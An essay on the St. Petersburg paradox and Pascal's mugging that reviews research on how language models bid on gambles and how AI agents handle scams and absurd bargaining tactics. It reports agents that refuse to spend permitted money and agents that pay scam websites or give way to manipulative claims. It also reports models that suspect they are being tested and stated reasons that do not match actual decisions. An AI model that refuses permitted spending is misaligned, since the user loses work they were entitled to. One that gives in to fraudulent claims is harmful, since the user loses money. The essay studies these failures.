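In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the game pays 2ⁿ dollars, so heads on the first toss pays 2 dollars, on the second 4, and on the third 8. The game has infinitely many possible prizes, each twice as large as the one before and half as likely, whereas a lottery ticket offers one unlikely prize.

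Heads first appears on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible ending adds one dollar to the game's expected value, and there are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected value is infinite. An agent that chose by expected value alone would pay any price to play, although the game pays 4 dollars or less three times out of four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, and it is named after the St. Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel published a solution in 1738.

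The sum also shows how much a bid depends on improbable prizes. The first ten endings, down to a chance of about one in a thousand, add 10 dollars. The next ten, down to about one in a million, add another 10, and the ten after that, down to about one in a billion, add 10 more. A risk-neutral player who bids 40 dollars is therefore counting on prizes with a chance well below one in a billion.

### Reasons to bid little

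Daniel Bernoulli's solution was that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. He measured the utility of money by its logarithm. For a player with no other wealth, the expected utility of the game is

Σ (1/2ⁿ) × log 2ⁿ = log 2 × Σ n/2ⁿ = 2 log 2 = log 4

so the game is worth the same as 4 dollars for certain. Players who pay out of existing wealth can afford more risk. The same formula gives a top bid of about 10.95 dollars for someone with 1,000 dollars and 20.88 for a millionaire.

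Another reason is that no bank can pay without limit. Suppose the bank has 2²⁰ dollars, just over a million, and hands over everything if it owes more. Each of the first 20 possible endings still adds a dollar to the expected value. The chance of a longer game is 1 in 2²⁰, and any longer game pays 2²⁰ dollars, so together they add one more dollar, for a total of 21. A bank a thousand times richer would raise the expected value by only about 10 dollars.

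The naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 for what is now called small-probability neglect. He thought that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of about 1 in 10,000 of dying within the next day, and concluded that people may ignore any chance that small. Only the first 13 endings of the game are more likely than that, so the game is worth 13 dollars to a player who follows his rule.

None of these answers has ended the debate. Larger prizes can make the expected logarithm infinite too. The encyclopedia also cites the philosophers Hájek and Smithson, who argue that doubting the bank doesn't solve the problem, because the expected value stays infinite with any credence above zero that the bank will pay in full.

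People bid even less than most of these rules suggest. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that people bidding real money typically offered less than twice the smallest prize, or less than 4 dollars in the version above. They think people judge the game by its median payoff instead of its mean.

### What 28 models bid

In June 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested 28 models on the game in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models from the Qwen family. The prompt explained the rules and asked for the most the model would pay "each time". It required a single dollar amount and gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples. The researchers switched off reasoning in nearly all the models, though o3 and Grok-4 reasoned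 at medium effort. They asked each question 10 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at 0.7, and took the median answer as the model's bid.

At temperature 0.7, 26 of the 28 models bid a finite amount, with a median of 10 dollars. At temperature 0, the count was 25 and the median was 20 dollars. Sensible caution could explain these bids, since a player with logarithmic utility would bid 10 dollars if he had about 500 dollars, and 20 dollars if he had about half a million.

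The models bid low even though they could calculate that the expected value was infinite. Huang and colleagues excluded models that couldn't, such as Llama 3 70B. In another version of the prompt, they asked for the expected value before the bid. At both temperatures, 23 of the 28 models still bid a finite amount. The median bid was 10 dollars at temperature 0 and 20 dollars at the higher temperature, the reverse of the original result. This prompt gave no example amounts, so the examples in the original prompt can't fully explain bids of this size.

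This departs from the near risk neutrality that newer models show at even odds. It also differs from GPT-4o's pricing of simple gambles in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), where the model valued a 1 percent chance of 400 dollars at exactly 4 dollars, its expected value, while the median person valued it at 12 dollars.

### Paying more for a worse game

Huang and colleagues then changed one rule so that the game stopped after 20 tosses. A player who had seen no heads by then won 2²⁰ dollars, or $1,048,576. The expected value is 20 × 1 + 1 = 21 dollars, the same as with the million-dollar bank.

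The researchers labelled a model "computationally rational" on this version if it bid exactly 21 dollars or made an infinite or infeasible bid. The label applied to 26 of the 28 models at temperature 0.7 and 25 at temperature 0. The researchers report that most models bid the expected value.

But the full game never pays less than the shortened one. If heads comes up within 20 tosses, the two pay the same. If it doesn't, which happens about once in a million plays, the shortened game pays 2²⁰ dollars and the full game pays at least 2²¹. Decision theorists therefore say that the full game *dominates* the shortened one, and a player should be willing to pay at least as much for it. All the rules described above are consistent with this.

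| How the player values the game | Full game | Stopped at 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Infinite | $21 |
| Expected value, with a bank that has 2²⁰ dollars | $21 | $21 |
| Expected value, ignoring endings rarer than 1 in 10,000 | $13 | $13 |
| Logarithmic utility, no other wealth | $4 | A fraction of a cent less |
| Logarithmic utility, $1,000 of other wealth | $10.95 | A fraction of a cent less |

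A model that bids 10 dollars for the full game and 21 for the shortened one doesn't fit any of these rows. The study doesn't list each model's bids, but its totals imply that such reversals were common. At temperature 0.7, the median finite bid for the full game was 10 dollars, so at least 13 models bid 10 or less. Only two models fell outside the "computationally rational" group on the shortened game, so at least 11 of the 28 must have bid more than twice as much for the worse game. At temperature 0, the same reasoning gives at least ten reversals, but some of those models might have bid 20 dollars for the full game and 21 for the shortened one.

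Reversals like these would cost an agent money. Suppose the office agent can buy a ticket for the full game at 12 dollars on Monday and a ticket for the shortened game at 20 dollars on Tuesday. With bids of 10 dollars for the full game and 21 for the shortened one, it would turn down the first ticket and buy the second, spending 8 dollars more on a game that can never pay more than the full one.

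I would give much more weight to whether a model bids more for the worse game than to whether its bids resemble a person's, though the study emphasizes resemblance. People disagree about how much risk to take, and a low bid and a high one can both be reasonable. But paying extra for the worse game is a mistake however much risk one is willing to take. Researchers also can't infer the model's beliefs or values from such bids, because no single set of credences and utilities would produce both bids if the model believed the stated rules.

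The encyclopedia quotes an argument by Hájek and Nover that each shortened game sets a lower limit on the value of the full one. A model that bids the expected value of each shortened game, 21 dollars for 20 tosses, 31 for 30 and so on, therefore can't consistently name any finite price for the full game. The few models that made infinite bids may have been the most consistent, even though their answers look the least human.

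A reversal could come from distrust of the seller, but a simpler explanation is that models give the expected value when it's finite and a customary small amount when it isn't. A player could reasonably trust the shortened game more, because a million-dollar prize is at least possible, while someone who promises unlimited prizes is probably lying, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out. But the models were only asked to imagine the game, with no information about who would pay.

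### Repeated games, wealth and occupation

The caution also weakened when the prompt mentioned a budget. In one variant, the player had 10,000 dollars and could play 100 times at a fixed price, so he could pay at most 100 dollars a game. Bidding that maximum counted as "computationally rational", and 15 of the 28 models did so at temperature 0 and 13 at temperature 0.7. When the prompt asked for the expected value first, the number rose to 22 at both temperatures.

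That is a terrible bid for anyone who minds losing the money. A player who paid 100 dollars a game for a hundred games would lose money more than 98 percent of the time. The games would typically pay back around 900 dollars in total, and recovering the 10,000 dollars spent would nearly always take at least one run of 13 tails.

Another variant gave the player either 100 or 10,000 dollars. A player with logarithmic utility would bid about 8 dollars in the first case and 14 in the second. At each temperature, 13 models bid all their money or an infinite amount, which was labeled "computationally rational", ten responded weakly or not at all to the difference in wealth, and only five raised their bids moderately. For an agent with a fixed budget, such as the office agent with its 200 dollars, the worry these results raise outweighs the reassurance from the low bids in the original game. The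 question may have misled some models, though, because a model that is given a budget, asked for a "maximum amount" and allowed to write only a number may just repeat the budget.

The last variant described the player as an agricultural sorter, a nurse or a computer systems manager in Washington, with average pay of about $37,000, $119,000 and $235,000 respectively. The study counted a model as human-like if its bids rose with each step in pay. Only four models met this standard at temperature 0, and six at temperature 0.7. The rest gave flat or irregular bids.

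This is weak evidence against the models. If each worker's wealth equalled a year's pay, logarithmic utility would imply bids of about $16, $18 and $19, and rounding to the nearest $5 or $10 would make at least two of them the same. A role can also affect other kinds of gambling. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that economic personas strongly changed how long GPT-4.1 kept playing in a simulated casino, although the risk scores it gave didn't consistently predict its bet sizes.

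### Human roles and instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues also tried adding "Imagine you are a human" to the question. They compared 112 profiles, one for each model on each of the four variants. At temperature 0, the added words moved 23 profiles towards the human-like label, moved 5 away from it and left 73 unchanged. The other 11 were human-like both times. They also compared 140 bids, including those in the original game, of which 32 fell, 86 stayed the same and 22 rose. In the original game alone, seven bids rose and four fell.

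On the shortened game, the human role improved only one model's label at each temperature. When the prompt also asked for the expected value first, the role improved the labels of 14 of the 28 models at temperature 0 and 15 at 0.7. Perhaps a model that can give only one number gives the expected value, but can answer as a person once it has written the expected value on a separate line. If so, some of the 21-dollar bids may reflect how models interpreted the question rather than what they would pay. Asking for the expected value wasn't enough by itself, because 25 models still got the "computationally rational" label when the prompt didn't mention a human.

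To test the effect of instruction tuning, the researchers compared three instruction-tuned Qwen models with their base versions. At temperature 0, the tuned models bid less in 25 of 48 cases, the same in 18 and more in 5. But only 10 of 42 profiles improved according to the main count, or 12 according to a table in the appendix. At temperature 0.7, the tuned models bid less in 20 cases and more in 10.

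Tuning may make models bid less without making their bids more coherent, but three pairs of models from one family can't establish that. The count of 42 profiles also overstates the number of separate tests, because it includes each occupation profile three times and each wealth profile twice. In one pair, the supposed base model may already have had instruction tuning, since its listed name, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lacks the word "Base" that marks the other two.

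### Is the caution only superficial?

Huang and colleagues conclude that models can produce human-looking bids without deciding as people do. The repeated game and the reversals support this, but the labels are a poor measure of it. The researchers based the labels on earlier studies of people and, as they acknowledge, didn't give the same prompts to human subjects. On the shortened game, they counted a model as human-like only if it bid less than on the full game. But Hayden and Platt found that shortening the game had only a weak effect on people's bids. A model that bid 10 dollars for both games would be sensible and close to human behaviour, but it wouldn't be labelled human-like.

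People seem to bid more consistently across versions of the game than these models did. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that a single rule of thumb fitted the bids of both experts and novices on several versions. Many of the 28 models would need at least two rules, one for games with a finite expected value and another for the original.

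The format is a more serious limitation. Most models had reasoning turned off and could answer only with a number, so they could not work out that the shortened game was a worse version of a familiar one. No published replication appears to have let the models reason at length, and the study doesn't give separate results for o3 and Grok-4. The closest evidence is from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models with matched human subjects on other gambles and found that reasoning models tended towards rational choices. Theorists disagree about the rational bid in this game, so that finding doesn't predict what a reasoning model would bid, but it would be surprising if such models ranked the two games in the wrong order as often.

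Even with more reasoning, however, models' prices and choices often disagree. The blog post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models chose between pairs of gambles and, in separate conversations, named a selling price for each gamble. The choice and the prices ranked the gambles differently 48.4 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. A model's bid for the St. Petersburg game might therefore be inconsistent with its answer to an offer to play for 15 dollars. Disagreement was rare when one gamble plainly dominated the other, which suggests that models can respect dominance when they recognize it.

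The low bids are especially hard to interpret because the game is famous, and Pascal's mugging has the same problem. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, writes that people are rarely willing to pay more than 10 dollars, and Daniel Bernoulli wrote that any fairly reasonable man would sell his chance for 20 ducats. Models have probably read many such remarks, and their median bids were 10 and 20 dollars. The shortened game has no answer as well known, so a model would have to calculate one.

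Changing the smallest prize would help to show whether a model bids low from recall or from caution. Hayden and Platt found that people's bids rose in proportion to the smallest prize. If every prize were a thousand times larger, so that the smallest was 2,000 dollars instead of 2, a player who judged the game by its median payoff would bid a thousand times more. A model that had only memorised the usual answer might still bid 10 dollars, even though the game would pay at least 2,000.

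## Do models pay Pascal's mugger?

No controlled study appears to have tested a current language model on Pascal's mugging. The closest thing to a direct test is a casual exchange that ChatGPT users have shared online. The user asks the model to pick a number, says that the choice saved 42 lives, and asks for another number. A higher number would presumably save more people, but ChatGPT picked a negative one. Someone who repeated the exchange also got a negative number from GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't pick 100 either, though it was apparently the best choice. Asked separately, Opus 4.5 leaned towards ignoring the claim, because an AI that jumped to 100 on a user's word would be easy to exploit.

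These tries are too few to estimate a rate, but they are interesting because picking 100 costs nothing, whereas the mugger wants five dollars. A model that chose by expected value and gave the user's story any credence would pick 100, unless it thought the opposite story was just as likely. So either the models weren't doing that calculation, or they thought the two stories were equally likely and offset each other.

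### Absurd claims and ordinary scams

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research study by Huang, Payne and colleagues, provides better evidence on whether absurd claims can make an agent lose money. The researchers had model agents haggle over ten coffee beans, each worth 4 dollars to the seller, so any lower price was a loss. They generated about 30,000 bargaining tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles and gave them to a buyer played by GPT-5. In one, the buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at 2 dollars a bean. In another, it claimed that its wallet algorithm was mathematically unable to pay more than 3.

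Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss in 0.2 percent of these negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1 percent. When GPT-5 negotiated with itself without such tactics, it made no losing deals in 1,000 rounds. So the larger models rejected nearly all of the nonsense. But the published examples involve invented rules and emergencies, not vast rewards, so they don't show whether a huge promised payoff would sway a model that doubts the claim.

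Ordinary scams worked much more often in another test. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents to them on everyday errands, such as booking a rental. Across six models, the agents completed the harmful step in 492 of 2,262 runs, or about 22 percent. The rate ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The websites ran locally, and no money changed hands.

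Advance-fee fraud, in which the victim is promised a large sum in return for a small payment, is the closest of these scams to Bostrom's version of the mugging. It succeeded between 10 and 27 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 19 percent for prize fraud and 11 to 58 percent for investment fraud. One agent clicked to continue after noting that a 200-dollar plan promised a total return of 8,000 percent after 450 days.

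The two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't conclude that absurd claims are less persuasive than ordinary fraud. But an agent might plausibly dismiss a coffee treaty and still pay an "activation fee", because the fee looks like a normal step in a purchase. If so, a mugger might be more likely to get the five dollars by calling it a processing charge than by making claims about the Matrix.

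One model's results are also a poor guide to how other models from the same developer will behave. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), 12 models bought data from simulated sellers using a digital currency. Some sellers asked for a second payment for data the model had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. GPT-6 Astra avoided all 127 traps it encountered. Each model attempted each task only once, the charges could be as small as a tenth of a cent, and the company behind the benchmark also runs the service that connected the models. Even so, the difference between the two Claude models is hard to attribute to chance.

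### Advice and action

A model that can identify a scam when asked may still pay the scammer. When Wu and colleagues asked the same agents whether each website was legitimate, they identified 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them. The question probably prompted the agents to look for fraud, so this doesn't show that they had recognised it when they paid. But in 220 of the 492 runs in which the agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead.

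Adding a sentence to the errand to warn that some websites may be scams lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points in the three models tested, and lowered the completion rate on legitimate websites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only 1 point.

If someone describes a Pascal's mugging in a chat window and asks what the model would do, the answer may overstate how well the model would resist as an agent. The question invites suspicion, as the warning does, but an agent halfway through a list of office purchases gets no such hint.

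Agents can also be too reluctant to spend. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a real card with five dollars on it and told them to spend it however they liked. Seven refused, one stalled, and three gave the money to charity, one with a human completing the payment. The paper is humorous and ran each set-up only once, but Yudkowsky's mugger also asks for five dollars. An agent that won't spend five dollars on anything will refuse the mugger too, so we can't learn from its refusal how it handles tiny probabilities.

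The persona a prompt gives the model also matters. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), ten models each played both sides of a common scam in which the seller offers an item for free and asks only for a delivery fee. The buyers had four personas, from credulous to guarded. Over 1,200 conversations, only one of these personas stopped the scam, and sellers could sometimes deceive that one too.

### Why would a model refuse?

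A model that buys printer paper without objection could still refuse the mugger for several reasons. For each reason, the table gives one change to the prompt that would reverse the refusal.

| Reason for refusing | Change to the prompt | What the model would then do |
|---|---|---|
| Very low credence | A much larger payoff | Pay, unless its credence falls as fast as the payoff rises |
| Small-probability neglect | Evidence that lifts the probability above the model's threshold | Pay, if the payoff is large enough |
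| A limit on how much any outcome can count | A much lower price | Pay |
| A policy against giving in to pressure | The same odds and payoff, with nobody making a demand | Pay, if the expected value is high enough |
| Recognition of a scam or a famous puzzle | The same facts in unfamiliar words | Pay, if the expected value is high enough |
| Belief that the scene is a test | Convincing signs that the money is real | Decide as it would with real money, which might still mean refusing |

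Small-probability neglect and a limit on value are easy to confuse, because in both cases raising the payoff doesn't change the model's decision. Varying the price distinguishes them. Suppose a model gives the mugger's claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true and values no outcome at more than a million dollars. The mugger's offer is worth at most one dollar to it, so it would refuse to pay five dollars but would pay 50 cents. A model that treated one in a million as zero would refuse to pay anything.

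Theorists have argued about which of these an advanced AI would show. In *Fanaticism in AI*, Jake argues that a superintelligent system would be fanatical because it would maximise expected utility. A commenter replied that it might have a bounded utility function, and Jake agreed that it might. Neither tested a model, and the argument gives little reason to expect fanaticism from language models that don't maximise expected utility.

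At least some models may be following a fixed policy. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of requests that would break a duty-based moral principle, while Grok 4.2 was the most inclined of the leading models to judge by consequences. System prompt instructions shifted Gemini 3.1 Pro's moral outlook the most. These tests didn't involve tiny probabilities, but they suggest another check, which is to instruct a model to judge only by consequences and see whether it starts paying the mugger.

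A model can stop because it recognizes a familiar tactic, before it has weighed the evidence. In ScamWorld, the agents stopped and warned the user in 1,700 runs, but in 817 of these they did so before the decisive evidence had appeared on screen. The Microsoft researchers saw something similar in the coffee market, where models often named familiar pressure tactics in their reasoning and resisted them, but sometimes gave in to unfamiliar ones. They hypothesize that safety training covers the tactics that work on people but leaves gaps elsewhere.

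Suspicion of a test is the hardest explanation to check. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, refused the five-dollar card and correctly guessed that the offer was for a research paper. It could guess this because the draft was in the folder where it was running. Telling a model that the money is real may not help. Doing so had a small effect in ScamWorld, which could mean that the agents already took the payments to be real, or that they didn't believe what they were told.

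### Many muggers, or one bad counterparty

A model might also refuse because it has an argument. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who is more careful about his credences. When the mugger promises x days of bliss, this Pascal's credence that he will deliver is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

A single promise then has an expected value of less than a millionth of a day, however large x is. The mugger replies that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise. If x is 100, this raises the expected value to about 10²³ days. Pascal can lower his credences again, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet. Similarly, a model whose credence falls fast enough to resist a sender who raises his offer could still give in to one who changes the terms.

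A stranger then gives the "many muggers" reply, modelled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. If Pascal refuses, some other being might reward him for it with the same bliss. He has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger's trick was to draw attention to one remote possibility and away from equally remote ones that favour refusing.

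Hiller and Hasan argue that small chances of good and bad outcomes cancel out when the possibilities would overturn what we know about how the world works. They don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. A car trip, for example, has a slight chance of making the climate worse, with no equal chance of making it better to offset that.

The weak point of this reply is that refusing must be almost exactly as likely as paying to bring the same reward. With Bostrom's numbers, the mugger's offer is worth 100 expected days and the wallet is worth one. If refusing were 99 percent as likely as paying to bring the reward, paying would gain Pascal one expected day, just enough to make up for the wallet. If the mugger offered ten times as much, refusing would have to be 99.9 percent as likely for Pascal to break even. Hiller and Hasan answer that, from Pascal's point of view, he has no reason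 to favour either possibility. Yudkowsky had already denied in 2007 that this kind of reply solves the problem.

The mugger's request may count against him, though. A being who could give out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for the money in someone's wallet, so the request is evidence that he is a thief and not worth dealing with. Hiller and Hasan use this point to support their own reply. On its own, the point only lowers the credence in his promise by some factor, which a larger promise can offset. Combined with the many-muggers reply, it gives a reason to think paying is no more likely to bring the reward than refusing.

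The two arguments would look different in a transcript. A model using the many-muggers reply would describe a possible result of keeping the money, such as a reward from a rival being, and compare its likelihood and size with those of the mugger's offer. Calling the claim absurd wouldn't count as this reply. A model that considered the mugger a bad counterparty would ask who he is, why he needs five dollars, and whether he could pay first or show that he had kept earlier promises.

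Changing the sender would help to check which argument the model relied on. Suppose the office manager, who is honest and has nothing to gain, sincerely tells the agent that a five-dollar payment will save a trillion people in another universe. The agent now has little reason to distrust the sender, but the many-muggers reply still applies, because the claim would overturn physics just as much.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

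A transcript can be misleading even when its argument is clear. In ScamWorld, 317 of the 354 deceived agents that voiced a concern cited the user's request as their reason for going ahead. But of the 1,700 agents that stopped, 1,230 said that the same kind of request did *not* authorise the website's terms. On 105 tasks, different models reported the same main concern and then made opposite decisions. Wu and colleagues therefore treat these explanations as what the agents wrote, not as established causes of their decisions. In 164 of the deceived runs, the agent raised a specific concern in its reasoning but never in its responses.

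An informal test of Newcomb's problem gives a neater example. In this puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a blogger asked seven models from early 2026 for their personal answers, and all of them took only the closed box. The blogger then asked whether they would change their answers if the closed box's prize were 1,001 dollars instead of a million.

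DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini 3 became much less confident. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99 percent of the time and calculated an average of about 991 dollars for one box (0.99 × 1,001) and 1,010 dollars for both (0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001). Grok 4 got nearly the same figures but still took one box, so you couldn't tell from the arithmetic alone which model would switch.

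Claude Opus 4.5 also kept its answer, but wrote that part of the appeal of one box had been the size of the prize. A mugger would hope to exploit that appeal, although the remark may not describe anything that happened inside the model. The blogger asked each model only a few times and warned that the wording could have affected the answers, so the test can't establish how any of these models generally decides.

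### An experiment

The most useful experiment would therefore rely on how choices change, not on the reasons models give. It could use the office agent and offer its employer a large sum of money in return for five dollars. Dollars are better than lives here, because we know roughly what they are worth to an office. The design would vary five features:

- **Payoff:** a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion dollars.
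- **Odds:** either the employer tells the agent that the chance of payment is one in a million, or nobody gives any odds. If the sender gave them, the agent could reasonably disbelieve them.
- **Who gains:** either the sender keeps the five dollars or a machine destroys them.
- **Wording:** either Bostrom's mugger with his magical powers, or the same deal in the language of invoices and processing fees.
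- **Role:** either a user asks whether to pay, or the agent has a working payment tool and a budget.

Crossing these gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 prompts. With odds of one in a million, the four payoffs have expected values of $0.001, $1, $1,000 and $1,000,000. An agent that believed those odds and chose by expected value would refuse the first two offers and accept the last two.

If a model never paid in 300 runs of a prompt, the 3/n rule would put its payment rate on that prompt below about 1 percent. Running each of the 64 prompts 300 times would take 19,200 sessions per model. Another 30 sessions per prompt would ask only how likely the model thinks it is that the money will arrive, on at least two scales. The 1,200 two-sided conversations in *I Do Intend to Deliver* cost at most 18 dollars in total. At the same price per conversation, the whole experiment would cost about 320 dollars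 per model, though agents that use tools would probably cost more.

Researchers need to ask for a model's credence and its choice in separate sessions, because writing down a probability could prompt the model to calculate an expected value it would otherwise have ignored. They can then check whether the two answers fit. Suppose the mugger offers a billion dollars and the model states a credence of one in 10 million. The expected return is 100 dollars, so expected value doesn't explain a refusal, which must come from neglect, a limit on value, a policy or one of the other reasons. If the model states one in a trillion and pays anyway, the expected return is a tenth of a cent, so expected value doesn't explain the payment either.

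Comparing a model's choices with its stated credences matters most when the wording changes. A request for a processing fee sounds more plausible than a claim of magical powers, so a model could reasonably pay in the first case and not in the second. The difference would show that the model refused because the story was familiar only if it were larger than the stated credences can justify.

Two extra prompts would help to interpret refusals. One would offer the office agent an ordinary five-dollar purchase, to show whether it spends money at all. The other could have a stranger threaten a vast number of people unless the agent gives up a five-dollar discount. This adapts a case from *mhampton's shortform*, in which a stranger makes such a threat if Pascal picks five dollars' worth of apples from a park. mhampton suspects that leaving the apples alone is intuitively more reasonable than paying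 a mugger five dollars. An agent that chose by expected value would treat losing the discount and paying the mugger alike, while one with a rule against paying strangers might give up the discount and still refuse to pay.

The sender's identity should stay the same in every version of the test. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects it, in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* Models' choices depended on the size of the stake and on whether the other player was a human or an AI. If the sender also changed from a human to a program between versions, the researcher couldn't tell which change had affected the model's response.

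The table shows how to read the main patterns when the agent has real control of the budget.

| Payments by the agent | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Become more common as the promised sum rises, with no new evidence | Exploitable by Pascal's route, since the sender can always name a larger sum |
| Stay at, say, 15 percent whatever the sum | Exploitable by ordinary fraud, with the huge numbers adding nothing |
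| Are rare with the famous wording but common with the disguised one, beyond what the stated credences justify | Recognition of the story, which a mugger can get around by rewriting it |
| Are rare whenever a sender gains, in either wording, but common when nobody gains and the employer gives favourable odds | Distrust of the sender |
| Are rare everywhere, including for ordinary purchases | Reluctance to spend, with no bearing on the mugging |

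The first pattern needs to be compared with the sessions in which the employer gave the odds. When the odds are fixed and believable, an agent maximizing expected value should pay more often as the prize rises. Doing so becomes a weakness when the only evidence for the prize is the word of someone who profits from the payment, and the agent doesn't lower its credence enough to offset the larger prize.

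Distrust of the sender is probably closest to a sensible person's reason for refusing. Such a person would turn the mugger down at any price he named, while admitting that the chance wasn't quite zero, and might still buy a lottery ticket. This is a guess about people, though. To call a model's refusals human-like, researchers would have to give the same 64 prompts to human subjects, some of them spending real money, and find that their choices changed at the same points as the model's.
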